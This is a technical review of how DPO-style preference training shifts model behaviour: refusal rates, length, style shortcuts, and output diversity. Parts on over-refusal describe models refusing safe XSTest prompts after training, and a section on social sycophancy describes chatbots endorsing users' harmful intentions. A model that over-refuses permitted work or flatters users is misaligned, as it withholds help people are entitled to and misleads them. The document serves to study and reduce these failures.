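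Huang and Goyal used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts to train Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone.

This result need not conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that similar responses can make the winner less likely, because the two studies measure similarity differently. Razin and colleagues also found that the number of edits did not predict which winners would lose probability. Pairs with few edits worked badly without a gap in quality. When Huang and Goyal ignored reward and chose the most similar pairs, Llama-2 reached 14.8%, against 22.4% with the full DCRM score and 12.6% before training.

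One comparison kept the responses the same and changed only the labels. Each pair contained a response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. Llama-3.2's win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0% when a reward model picked the winner, but fell from 14.2% to 10.3% when Gemma's response always won. The reward model preferred Mistral's response in roughly 30% of pairs, so the fixed rule often penalized the response with the higher score. This shows the harm of getting the order wrong, which is a different error from penalizing a good response that really was the worse of the two.

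The fixed rule also made style a reliable clue to which response won. For instance, Gemma's responses contained more emojis, and the trained model picked up such traits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies the same risk by testing whether formatting alone can distinguish winners from losers.

To see what models learn from such pairs, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Only 36% to 43% of these differences were improvements in something relevant, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The others were in something irrelevant, such as tone, or favored the loser. Llama-2's answers before and after training showed a similar mix of differences. If two condolence notes are equally kind, they may differ mostly in style, and this result suggests that a model trained on them would learn the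 style.

### What a win rate can hide

AlpacaEval would reveal a general loss of quality, but it can miss the loss of acceptable alternatives. For one question, a model's expected raw win rate is

$$W(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, v(x,y)$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the chance that the judge prefers response $y$ to the answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Moving probability between two responses with the same $v$ leaves the win rate unchanged. If the long condolence note has a 42% chance of winning and the short one has a 40% chance, a model that writes each half the time scores 41%. A model that never writes the short note scores 42%, so the benchmark records an improvement.

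People who prefer the short note would disagree, but the score reflects only the judge's preferences. AlpacaEval also uses a single answer to each question, so it can't show whether the model would have written something else on another try. Length control adjusts for one of the judge's biases but doesn't measure variety. The mathematics and knowledge tests in these studies don't measure it either, because a model needs only one way to reach the correct answer.

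*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect scores to stay steady when the loser's quality varies. It argues that penalizing a few good responses may not matter much because a language model has many other good responses available. It treats bad winners as a greater concern, since any probability that a bad winner gains must come from other responses, including good ones. The results of Pan and colleagues fit this argument.

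The argument is about whether the model can still give good answers in general, not any particular kind of good answer. It is also most convincing when the good losing answers have little in common. If they are all brief, the model may learn to avoid brevity itself and keep its win rate by giving only long answers.

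## Experiments on refusals, length and style

Measuring the length of a model's answers would show that it has learned to avoid brevity, something a benchmark win rate might not reveal. Refusals and headings are just as easy to count. Experiments that track these traits can show whether training makes them more or less common across all of a model's answers, and sometimes why.

There are at least three possible causes. The loser may have been a good response, and training made its useful traits rarer along with it. The judge may have favored a trait for its own sake. Or winners and losers may have differed in the trait only because of how developers built the dataset. Researchers could separate these causes by replacing the losers with bad responses, picking winners at random, or balancing the trait between winners and losers. Few experiments do any of this on purpose, but several come close.

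### When both responses are refusals

The clearest case comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at refusing unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. For each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench test set, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a response that complied. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner.

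For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's responses declined in nearly the same words and offered to help with something else. Either would have been acceptable, but the pairwise comparison required one to be labeled the loser.

After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the unsafe training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models' rates fell similarly on prompts outside the training data. Llama now wrote the pyramid scheme email. Trying to keep the models helpful might have reduced refusals, but the researchers had not tried to do so, and no refusal had ever lost to a compliant response.

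Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random, so a biased judge doesn't explain the drop. Random labels contain no general preference to learn, so a model can lower its loss on those pairs only by memorizing which text won. Both texts are refusals, so refusing largely cancels out of the comparison, just as negative meaning canceled out when a model learned to prefer "No" over "Never". Training therefore does little to keep refusals likely as it shifts probability among responses.

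Razin and colleagues also trained the models on each type of tied pair separately. Pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as the full dataset, so penalizing good losers was enough to cause the drop. But pairs of two compliant responses had the same effect, even though their losers deserved the penalty. The winners became less likely in these runs too, which suggests that the models weren't simply learning compliance from them. The common factor seems to be the similarity between winner and loser, whether or not the responses were good.

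The researchers compared three remedies. One added a supervised term to the loss to directly reward the model for making the winner more likely. Another replaced the models' own responses with human-labeled ones from a varied set of models. The last kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose two responses the model represents least similarly. The table shows the average change in the winner's log-probability.

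| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Human-labeled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised term |

Filtering worked even though the winning responses still became much less likely. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant response tended to have lower CHES scores than ties, so the filter favored pairs in which refusing was the main difference. When a winning refusal became less likely, the probability it lost could then shift to other refusals.

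However, most of the data had to be filtered out. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. The result with human-labeled responses is hard to attribute to the human labels, since the responses came from different models and were probably less alike. Both trained models were small and were trained only on unsafe prompts, so a developer who mixes in other data may see a smaller effect.

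### When training makes refusals too common

Preference training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for this, includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* to test a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned to reason about written safety policies before answering.

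They then built preference pairs in two ways. In the first, ordinary way, they sampled several responses from the fine-tuned model and ranked them with ShieldGemma, a model that estimates how harmful a response is. The winners and losers both followed the policies closely and differed little. In the second, they got worse losers by inserting misleading beliefs into the prompt, so that the model's reasoning violated the policies. They sampled the winners without those beliefs in the prompt.

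| Stage | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% |
| After fine-tuning on policy reasoning | 8.2% |
| After DPO with deliberately bad losers | 19.3% |
| After DPO with ordinary pairs | Up to 48.2% |

Penalizing good responses is a likely cause of the over-refusal, since the model refused far fewer safe requests when the losing responses were bad. The 48.2% is the worst result Kumarage and colleagues report for ordinary pairs, so the usual difference may be smaller. Over-refusal still more than doubled when the losing responses were bad, so penalizing good ones can't be the only cause.

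Acceptable responses that lost their comparisons also don't explain why refusals became more common here but rarer in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. The judge, ShieldGemma, might explain the difference. It rates harm, not helpfulness, so it is hard for another response to score better than a refusal. Between two safe responses, it may well favor the more cautious one, and DPO would then learn caution from a difference unrelated to following the policies. Razin and colleagues chose between refusals at random, so their labels didn't consistently favor caution. This explanation is an inference from how the two teams built their pairs, and relabeling the ordinary pairs at random could test it.

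The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small chatbot trained by the Chinese video company Bilibili. For unsafe requests, the team first paired winning refusals written by people with losing responses from the model itself. This inflated the refusal rate and caused *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of abilities the model had already learned. The side effects went away when the team instead used a system prompt to make the model write the winning refusals.

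Li and colleagues blame the high perplexity of the human-written refusals, which means that the model assigned their wording a low probability. An uncontrolled difference in authorship is a more likely explanation than an unlucky choice of losers, because changing the source of the winners solved the problem. If every winner sounds like a person and every loser sounds like the model, training also penalizes the model's usual way of writing, which its harmless answers share. When the model writes both responses, the main difference between them is whether it refuses.

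Using the same voice for the winner and loser therefore helps when one refuses and the other complies, because it isolates the behavior that the developer wants to change. If both are refusals, the shared voice leaves a model with almost nothing useful to learn.

### Over-refusal without any losers

A rival explanation doesn't involve comparisons at all. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, attribute over-refusal to the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. When a model learns to give response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability of the same response to another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts:

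$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x',x)$$

Here $K$ measures how much the same parameter changes affect the model's output on both prompts. If $K$ is large for a question about firing people one dislikes and a question about cutting jobs at a company, teaching the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second.

They demonstrated this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates example answers and no losing answers are penalized. The training data contained 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that resembled them. The two refusal rates rose together during training. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a plain question about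 how hurricanes form.

The similarity between harmful prompts and their lookalikes stayed high and fairly stable throughout. To reduce it, Lu, Xu and colleagues added an earlier training stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompts. They report that this reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability, which supports their explanation. Because they took 250 of the prompts for this stage from XSTest, one of their five tests of over-refusal, the other four tests are stronger evidence.

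Kumarage and colleagues also found over-refusal in a model trained without losing responses. After they fine-tuned Mistral on an existing set of safe responses, it refused 12.4% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 1.2%. A developer who sees over-refusal after preference training therefore can't assume that penalizing losing responses caused it.

The two explanations are compatible, however. Similarity between prompts explains how refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones, while the preference pairs influence how strongly training pushes the model toward refusing. Both DPO runs by Kumarage and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model, so the similarity between prompts should have been about the same at the start of each run. Over-refusal still differed by as much as 29 points between the runs, which suggests that the choice of pairs mattered too.

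### How a slight preference for length grows

Length has been a known problem with DPO since its early days. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on two older datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summary dataset, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and many of these responses were longer than almost any the judges had seen.

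The formula for the ideal model suggests how such a small difference could have such a large effect. Let $f$ be any measurable trait, such as length. Suppose that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair and that their scores are close together. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average difference in $f$ between winners and losers is then roughly the covariance of $f$ with the score, which measures how much the two rise together. In the ideal model, the average of $f$ rises by roughly the same covariance divided by beta. Combining the two gives

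$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f] \;\approx\; \frac{\bar f_w - \bar f_l}{\beta}$$

where $\bar f_w$ and $\bar f_l$ are the averages among winners and losers. At a beta of 0.1, the change in the model's answers is ten times the difference in the data. The table applies this to the two datasets, using the three values of beta that Park and colleagues tried.

| Dataset | Average length in the data | Estimate, beta 0.5 | Estimate, beta 0.1 | Estimate, beta 0.05 |
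|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 78 tokens | 85 | 117 | 156 |
| Summaries | 37 tokens | 42 | 64 | 91 |

These are rough estimates. For changes this large, they are accurate only if the score rises steadily with length and lengths follow a bell curve. Real training also may not reach the optimum. But the estimates are of the right order of magnitude, and the trained models wrote longer answers when beta was smaller.

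This estimate doesn't depend on the quality of the losing answers. If longer condolence notes win slightly more often than they lose, the model will write longer notes, even if every short note was good. The estimate also holds whether judges like length for its own sake or the longer answers contain more useful information.

Park and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which adds a term to the DPO loss:

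$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. When the winner is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so training pushes less on the pair than it does when the winner is shorter. With a suitable penalty, models trained at a small beta wrote answers as short as those from a beta of 0.5, and their win rates were up to about 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries.

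At the same beta, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to win rates, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to give long answers higher ratings. Much of the added length therefore seems not to have improved quality. This suggests that training amplified a slight preference for length in the data, not that short answers were bad.

### Whether the loss itself favors long answers

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO depends on length even when judges don't. DPO's implicit reward adds up the change in log-probability over every token, so many small changes can give a long winner a large reward. They conclude that DPO overestimates the reward when the winner is longer and underestimates it when the winner is shorter.

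The argument is incomplete, because a long loser has more tokens too. Suppose each of the winner's tokens gains 1% and each of the loser's loses 1%. The gap between a 200-token winner and a 60-token loser then grows as much as it would if their lengths were swapped. The change in the gap depends on the total number of tokens, so the sum alone doesn't make long winners count for more than long losers.

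Their experiment is more convincing. They trained Tülu-2-13B separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the winner was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. Their alternative method, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before calculating the rewards. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 49.7.

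| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Winner always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Winner always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the winners were shorter than the losers, DPO's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell to 6.0%, compared with 33.9% for SamPO. Both methods trained on the same pairs, so neither the judge nor the quality of the losers can explain the difference. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since longer losers make displacement more likely.

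How much length grows also depends on the starting model. On AlpacaEval questions, DPO lengthened Tülu's average answer from 262 tokens to 372, while SamPO produced 339. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average only went from 421 tokens to 422. Lu, Li and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training had stabilized the length of its answers. Its answers were also much longer to begin with, so lengthening them further may have helped less.

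Correcting for length can make answers too short. SimPO, a method that averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up, produced dialogue answers averaging 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. In one example, the preferred response in the data included a promise to send some links, while the SimPO model's answer was just "Sure!" With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO's answers still beat the starting model's 79% of the time, a higher win rate than DPO's. A developer who looked only at win rates would have missed that the model had stopped giving people information they needed.

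### Style as a clue to the winner

Some datasets are unbalanced because developers pick the winning response by which model wrote it. This is common in experiments on the delta learning hypothesis, the idea that a model can learn from the difference between two weak responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* examines what else a model might learn from pairs in which a larger model always wrote the winner and a smaller one the loser.

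Suppose the larger model uses headings in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. If the two models write independently, someone who knows only which responses have headings can identify the winner with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of the larger model's responses and 20% of the smaller one's have headings, the presence or absence of headings predicts which model wrote a response with 80% accuracy. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. Balancing a trait overall isn't enough either. If the larger model uses headings more often for mathematics and less often for code, the totals may match, but a model that can tell mathematics from code can still use headings as a clue within each subject.

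To see how large such differences are, the researchers used several pairs of models to generate new responses to the prompts in a public preference dataset from the developers of OLMo 2. They compared the new responses with the original ones, which many models had written and an AI judge had ranked.

| Winner over loser | Winner longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
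| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 |

Length was a strong clue for the Qwen and Gemma pairs but not for OLMo, whose responses differed in other aspects of style. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, leaving out length. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored a randomly chosen winning response above a randomly chosen losing one 83% of the time for one of the OLMo pairs, and 100% of the time for another pair of models, which the researchers chose as an extreme case.

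Models trained on these single-pair datasets did worse than those trained on the original data. OLMo-2-1B gained 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks with the original data but lost 0.1 points with the single-pair data. During training, models learned to tell winners from losers much more accurately on the single-pair datasets, but their benchmark scores barely improved, as expected if they were learning to recognize the author.

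The style shift most likely comes from an uncontrolled difference between the two models that wrote the responses. Judges' liking for length or bold text can't explain it, because no judge compared the responses in the single-pair datasets. The fixed rule penalized the smaller model's habits in every losing response, though many of those responses may have been fine and some may have been better than the winners.

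The evidence that style causes harm is still indirect, because the researchers didn't vary style while holding content fixed. They also argue that a marker the task requires can't identify the winner, since both responses would include it. But small models often forget such requirements, so a marker that appears mainly in winners could be a sign of following instructions, which the trained model ought to learn.

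A further test used responses from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark performance. A response from a higher tier always counted as the winner over one from a lower tier, so there was still no judge. Compared with the average single-pair dataset, this raised the gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.2 to 0.5 for Qwen1.5-4B. Mistral-7B's average didn't improve. All of these results were well below those from the judged dataset, so a wider mix of models seems to weaken the shortcut without replacing a judge.

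### Agreeing with the user

When users are the judges, they may reward a model for taking their side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies *social sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's actions more often than people would. The paper cites evidence that users trust sycophantic models more and rate them as higher quality, even though such models make users less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict.

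The likely cause in this case is a biased judge. A response that gently tells a user to apologize may be good advice and still lose to one that says the user did nothing wrong. The ratings show that preference training would tend to reward agreement, but they don't show how much of the agreement in current models comes from that training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose changing who judges responses. For each conflict, a copy of the model identifies the people the advice would affect and simulates whether each of them, and the user, would accept or veto a response. A response that everyone accepts beats one that somebody vetoes, so it never loses a comparison. This protects acceptable responses to the extent that the simulated judgments are right.

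Averaged over four models, this reduced how often the models endorsed statements of intent to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general advice questions, the gap between the models' endorsement rate and that of human advisers shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. In online disputes where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%.

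Training on the new pairs also had the unintended effect that the models sometimes answered as if they were another person in the conflict and described their own hurt feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had asked the model to write some responses from such a person's perspective, to get candidates that disagreed with the user. The models probably picked up the habit because those responses were more likely to push back and so won more often. An extra round of training fixed this, using pairs in which a response in an assistant's voice beat one in the voice of someone involved.

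## Output diversity in released models

Researchers test whether a model has lost good alternatives by sampling many responses to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ. A drop in this variety, called *diversity collapse*, can happen simply because the model makes fewer mistakes, so it is harmful only if good alternatives disappear too.

### Losses at each stage of training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked output diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The 13 copies they compared each have 7 billion parameters and share a base model, which was trained only to predict text. Models in the Think line reason at length before answering, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement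 learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, skip the first two stages.

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions about values. Their main measure relies on a separate model that turns each response into a list of numbers, $e_i$, representing its meaning. For $K$ responses, diversity is one minus the average similarity between pairs:

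$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Diversity is zero when a separate model classifies all the responses as having the same meaning. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
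| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both lines, the largest loss of diversity came during fine-tuning, before any training on pairwise comparisons. The Think examples came from only two models, and fine-tuning on them reduced diversity on every task. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and used examples from more sources, which restored some diversity. Its 38-point loss is therefore the net loss after both rounds of fine-tuning.

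DPO removed about 37% of the diversity that the Instruct line still had, but only about 11% of what the Think line had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line lost little because it had little left to lose, but that can't fully explain a difference in proportions. They add that DPO's gradient is proportional to the gap between the implicit rewards, so a collapsed model would receive only small updates, but the weight on a pair actually shrinks as that gap grows. A simpler explanation may be that the two lines trained on different pairs, since the Instruct data added multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

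In the Instruct line, DPO reduced diversity by 53 points on news summaries and 42 on algebra, but only 9 on stories. Fine-tuning had already halved the diversity of the stories, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what was left, 18% for stories compared with 66% for news summaries. If DPO mainly removed acceptable alternatives, one might instead expect the largest losses on open-ended requests such as stories.

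Much of the variety lost in the news summaries probably came from bad summaries. An AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 20% of the time before DPO and 95% of the time afterward. Summaries of Reddit posts lost a quarter of their diversity without a similar gain in quality, as their win rate fell from 72% to 70%.

### Variety among correct answers

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among the correct answers alone. If the narrowing came only from removing errors, this figure should stay the same. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The fourth column shows the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, and the last shows the share of narrowing that the paper reports as genuine.

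| Task | Drop, all answers | Drop, correct answers | Calculated share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% | 83% |
| Algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% | Under 10% |

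The scores imply that about 62% of the drop in diversity on MBPP came from narrowing among correct programs, so the reported 38% is probably the share that came from removing wrong ones. On HumanEval, nearly all of the drop came from removing wrong programs. The comparison with the base model is imperfect because that model solves fewer problems, so its correct programs come mostly from easier ones.

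Comparing the same scores for the Instruct model just before and just after DPO gives a closer look at its effect. Accuracy changed less during DPO, so the sets of problems solved before and after it should be more alike.

| Task | Accuracy | Diversity among correct answers | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 73% to 77% | 0.098 to 0.137 | +40% |
| Algebra | 56% to 51% | 0.110 to 0.067 | −39% |
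| Geometry | 26% to 23% | 0.140 to 0.082 | −41% |
| IFEval | 79% to 79% | 0.171 to 0.155 | −9% |
| HumanEval | 63% to 73% | 0.109 to 0.095 | −13% |
| MBPP | 32% to 33% | 0.098 to 0.059 | −40% |

DPO reduced the diversity of correct answers on five of the six tasks, and on algebra and geometry it also made the model slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that preference training can remove good alternatives as well as mistakes. But the result for programs depends on how diversity is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of working programs, diversity rose during DPO, from 0.59 to 0.67 on HumanEval and from 0.68 to 0.78 on MBPP.

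The study can't separate the effect of penalizing losing responses from that of reinforcing winning ones, and it didn't measure how good the losing responses were. Fine-tuning a model only on the winning responses from the same pairs would show how much of the drop in output diversity comes from imitating them.

The RL-Zero models are also inconclusive evidence, because they kept most of their diversity without any pairwise training but improved much less. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93% and Instruct 80%.

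Losing variety also makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each grade-school problem raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already very accurate and partly because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

### Repetition within and across chatbots

Olmo 3 is one family of fairly small models. Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range, sampling 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests in Infinity-Chat, the dataset whose human ratings showed disagreement between people and reward models. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of responses from the whole set had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

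Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river. On a two-dimensional plot, the responses appeared to form two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

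Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this interpretation, mainly because of the baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

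To build a better baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues took responses from the original study and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having an AI model label the text. The pairs' median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't mean two responses express the same idea.

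Some of the effect remains under this test. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within each of 15 mostly newer models when they requested metaphors about 12 topics, so the newer models were about as repetitive as the earlier ones by this measure.

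The critique also corrects the description of the time metaphors. Of 2,150 responses from the original study, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used a wide range of rare metaphors. One dominant metaphor is arguably a worse sign for diversity than two groups would be, but time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without a baseline, the metaphor's popularity among models could reflect either collapse or how people write. Neither study compares the models with their own base versions, so the results can't show how much of the repetition came from preference training.

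The two teams also drew different conclusions about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which considers fewer possible next tokens when the model is more confident. Most pairs of responses remained very similar, and the team argued for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that min-p may not increase diversity.

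They instead changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly, and they didn't measure quality. Still, the result suggests that the model can produce some alternatives that are rare by default. Someone who wants a brief condolence note may only need to ask for one, but this doesn't help a user who doesn't know what to ask for.

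### Other causes of diversity collapse

Narrow supervised data is the best-supported rival explanation, because the largest losses of diversity in Olmo 3 occurred before DPO. A model trained to imitate two others learns their habits even if training never penalizes an alternative. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more models, but the Instruct line used more sources and ended up no more diverse than the Think line, so broader supervised data may only delay the loss.

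A judge who favors typical text could also reduce diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that AI judges prefer text resembling their own. Suppose a response's score is its quality $q$ plus a bonus of $a$ times its log-probability under the reference model. The ideal model then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+a/\beta}\, e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, this bonus makes the common ones even more common. If a model writes a long condolence note 60% of the time and a short one 40%, and judges choose the long one 55% of the time because it is more typical, training with a beta of 0.1 would move the split to 92 to 8. The short note would lose most of its probability despite being just as good. This calculation shows how the bias could matter, but none of the experiments on Olmo 3 or Infinity-Chat measures how much it contributes.

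Collapse can also follow from the reward objective, even when the judge is fair. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that under the usual settings, the model that best meets the objective has little variety, so even a perfect algorithm would produce a narrow range of outputs. One reason is that a small beta, the weight on the KL penalty, magnifies small differences in reward.

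Giving all good responses the same reward leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of beta. If the reference model writes 99 long notes for every short one, the ideal model will too. Short notes remain rare, even though training hasn't penalized them relative to long ones.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives good but rare responses a higher reward. If $b$ is a common good response and $a$ a rare one, the two become equally likely in the ideal model when the reward for $a$ is

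$$R'(a) = R(b) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

With beta at 0.1, the short note would need a bonus of 0.46 to become as common as the long one. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this change increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But the method requires a way to decide which responses are good, because the same bonus would make rare bad responses more common.

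Researchers disagree about how much the penalty for departing from the reference model contributes to the loss of diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) focuses on reverse KL divergence, the standard measure of that departure, which is often said to favor a few likely outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the ideal model under forward KL divergence, the main alternative, can also produce a narrow range of outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward pushes models to collapse onto a few outputs and that the penalty only opposes this.

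The formula for the ideal model supports this last view, since without the penalty the highest-scoring response would get all the probability. This also casts doubt on Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that RL-Zero stayed diverse because it had no penalty. More likely, its training changed the model less. A drawback of the penalty is that raising beta to preserve variety also holds the model closer to everything else the reference model does, including its mistakes.

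### Controlling diversity separately

Slocum and colleagues address this drawback with soft preference learning, which splits the penalty into two parts:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the model spreads its probability over more responses, so alpha controls diversity. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is higher when the model writes responses that the reference model finds unlikely, so beta controls closeness to the reference model. When alpha and beta are equal, the objective is the ordinary one. If two responses start out equally likely, raising alpha from 0.1 to 1 while keeping beta at 0.1 increases the loser's share.

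| Judges' split | Alpha 0.1 (as in DPO) | Alpha 0.2 | Alpha 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 12% | 27% | 45% |
| 99 to 1 | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

The first row could represent the two condolence notes, in which case the method considerably raises the short note's share. The second could represent a good note and an insult, and at an alpha of 1 the model would write the insult once in every hundred tries. The method distinguishes narrow defeats from decisive ones but has no standard for what is acceptable, so a developer has to choose an alpha that preserves acceptable responses that lost without bringing back bad ones. These shares also assume many judges per pair, because the DPO-like version of the loss function still has no finite optimum when a pair has only one label.

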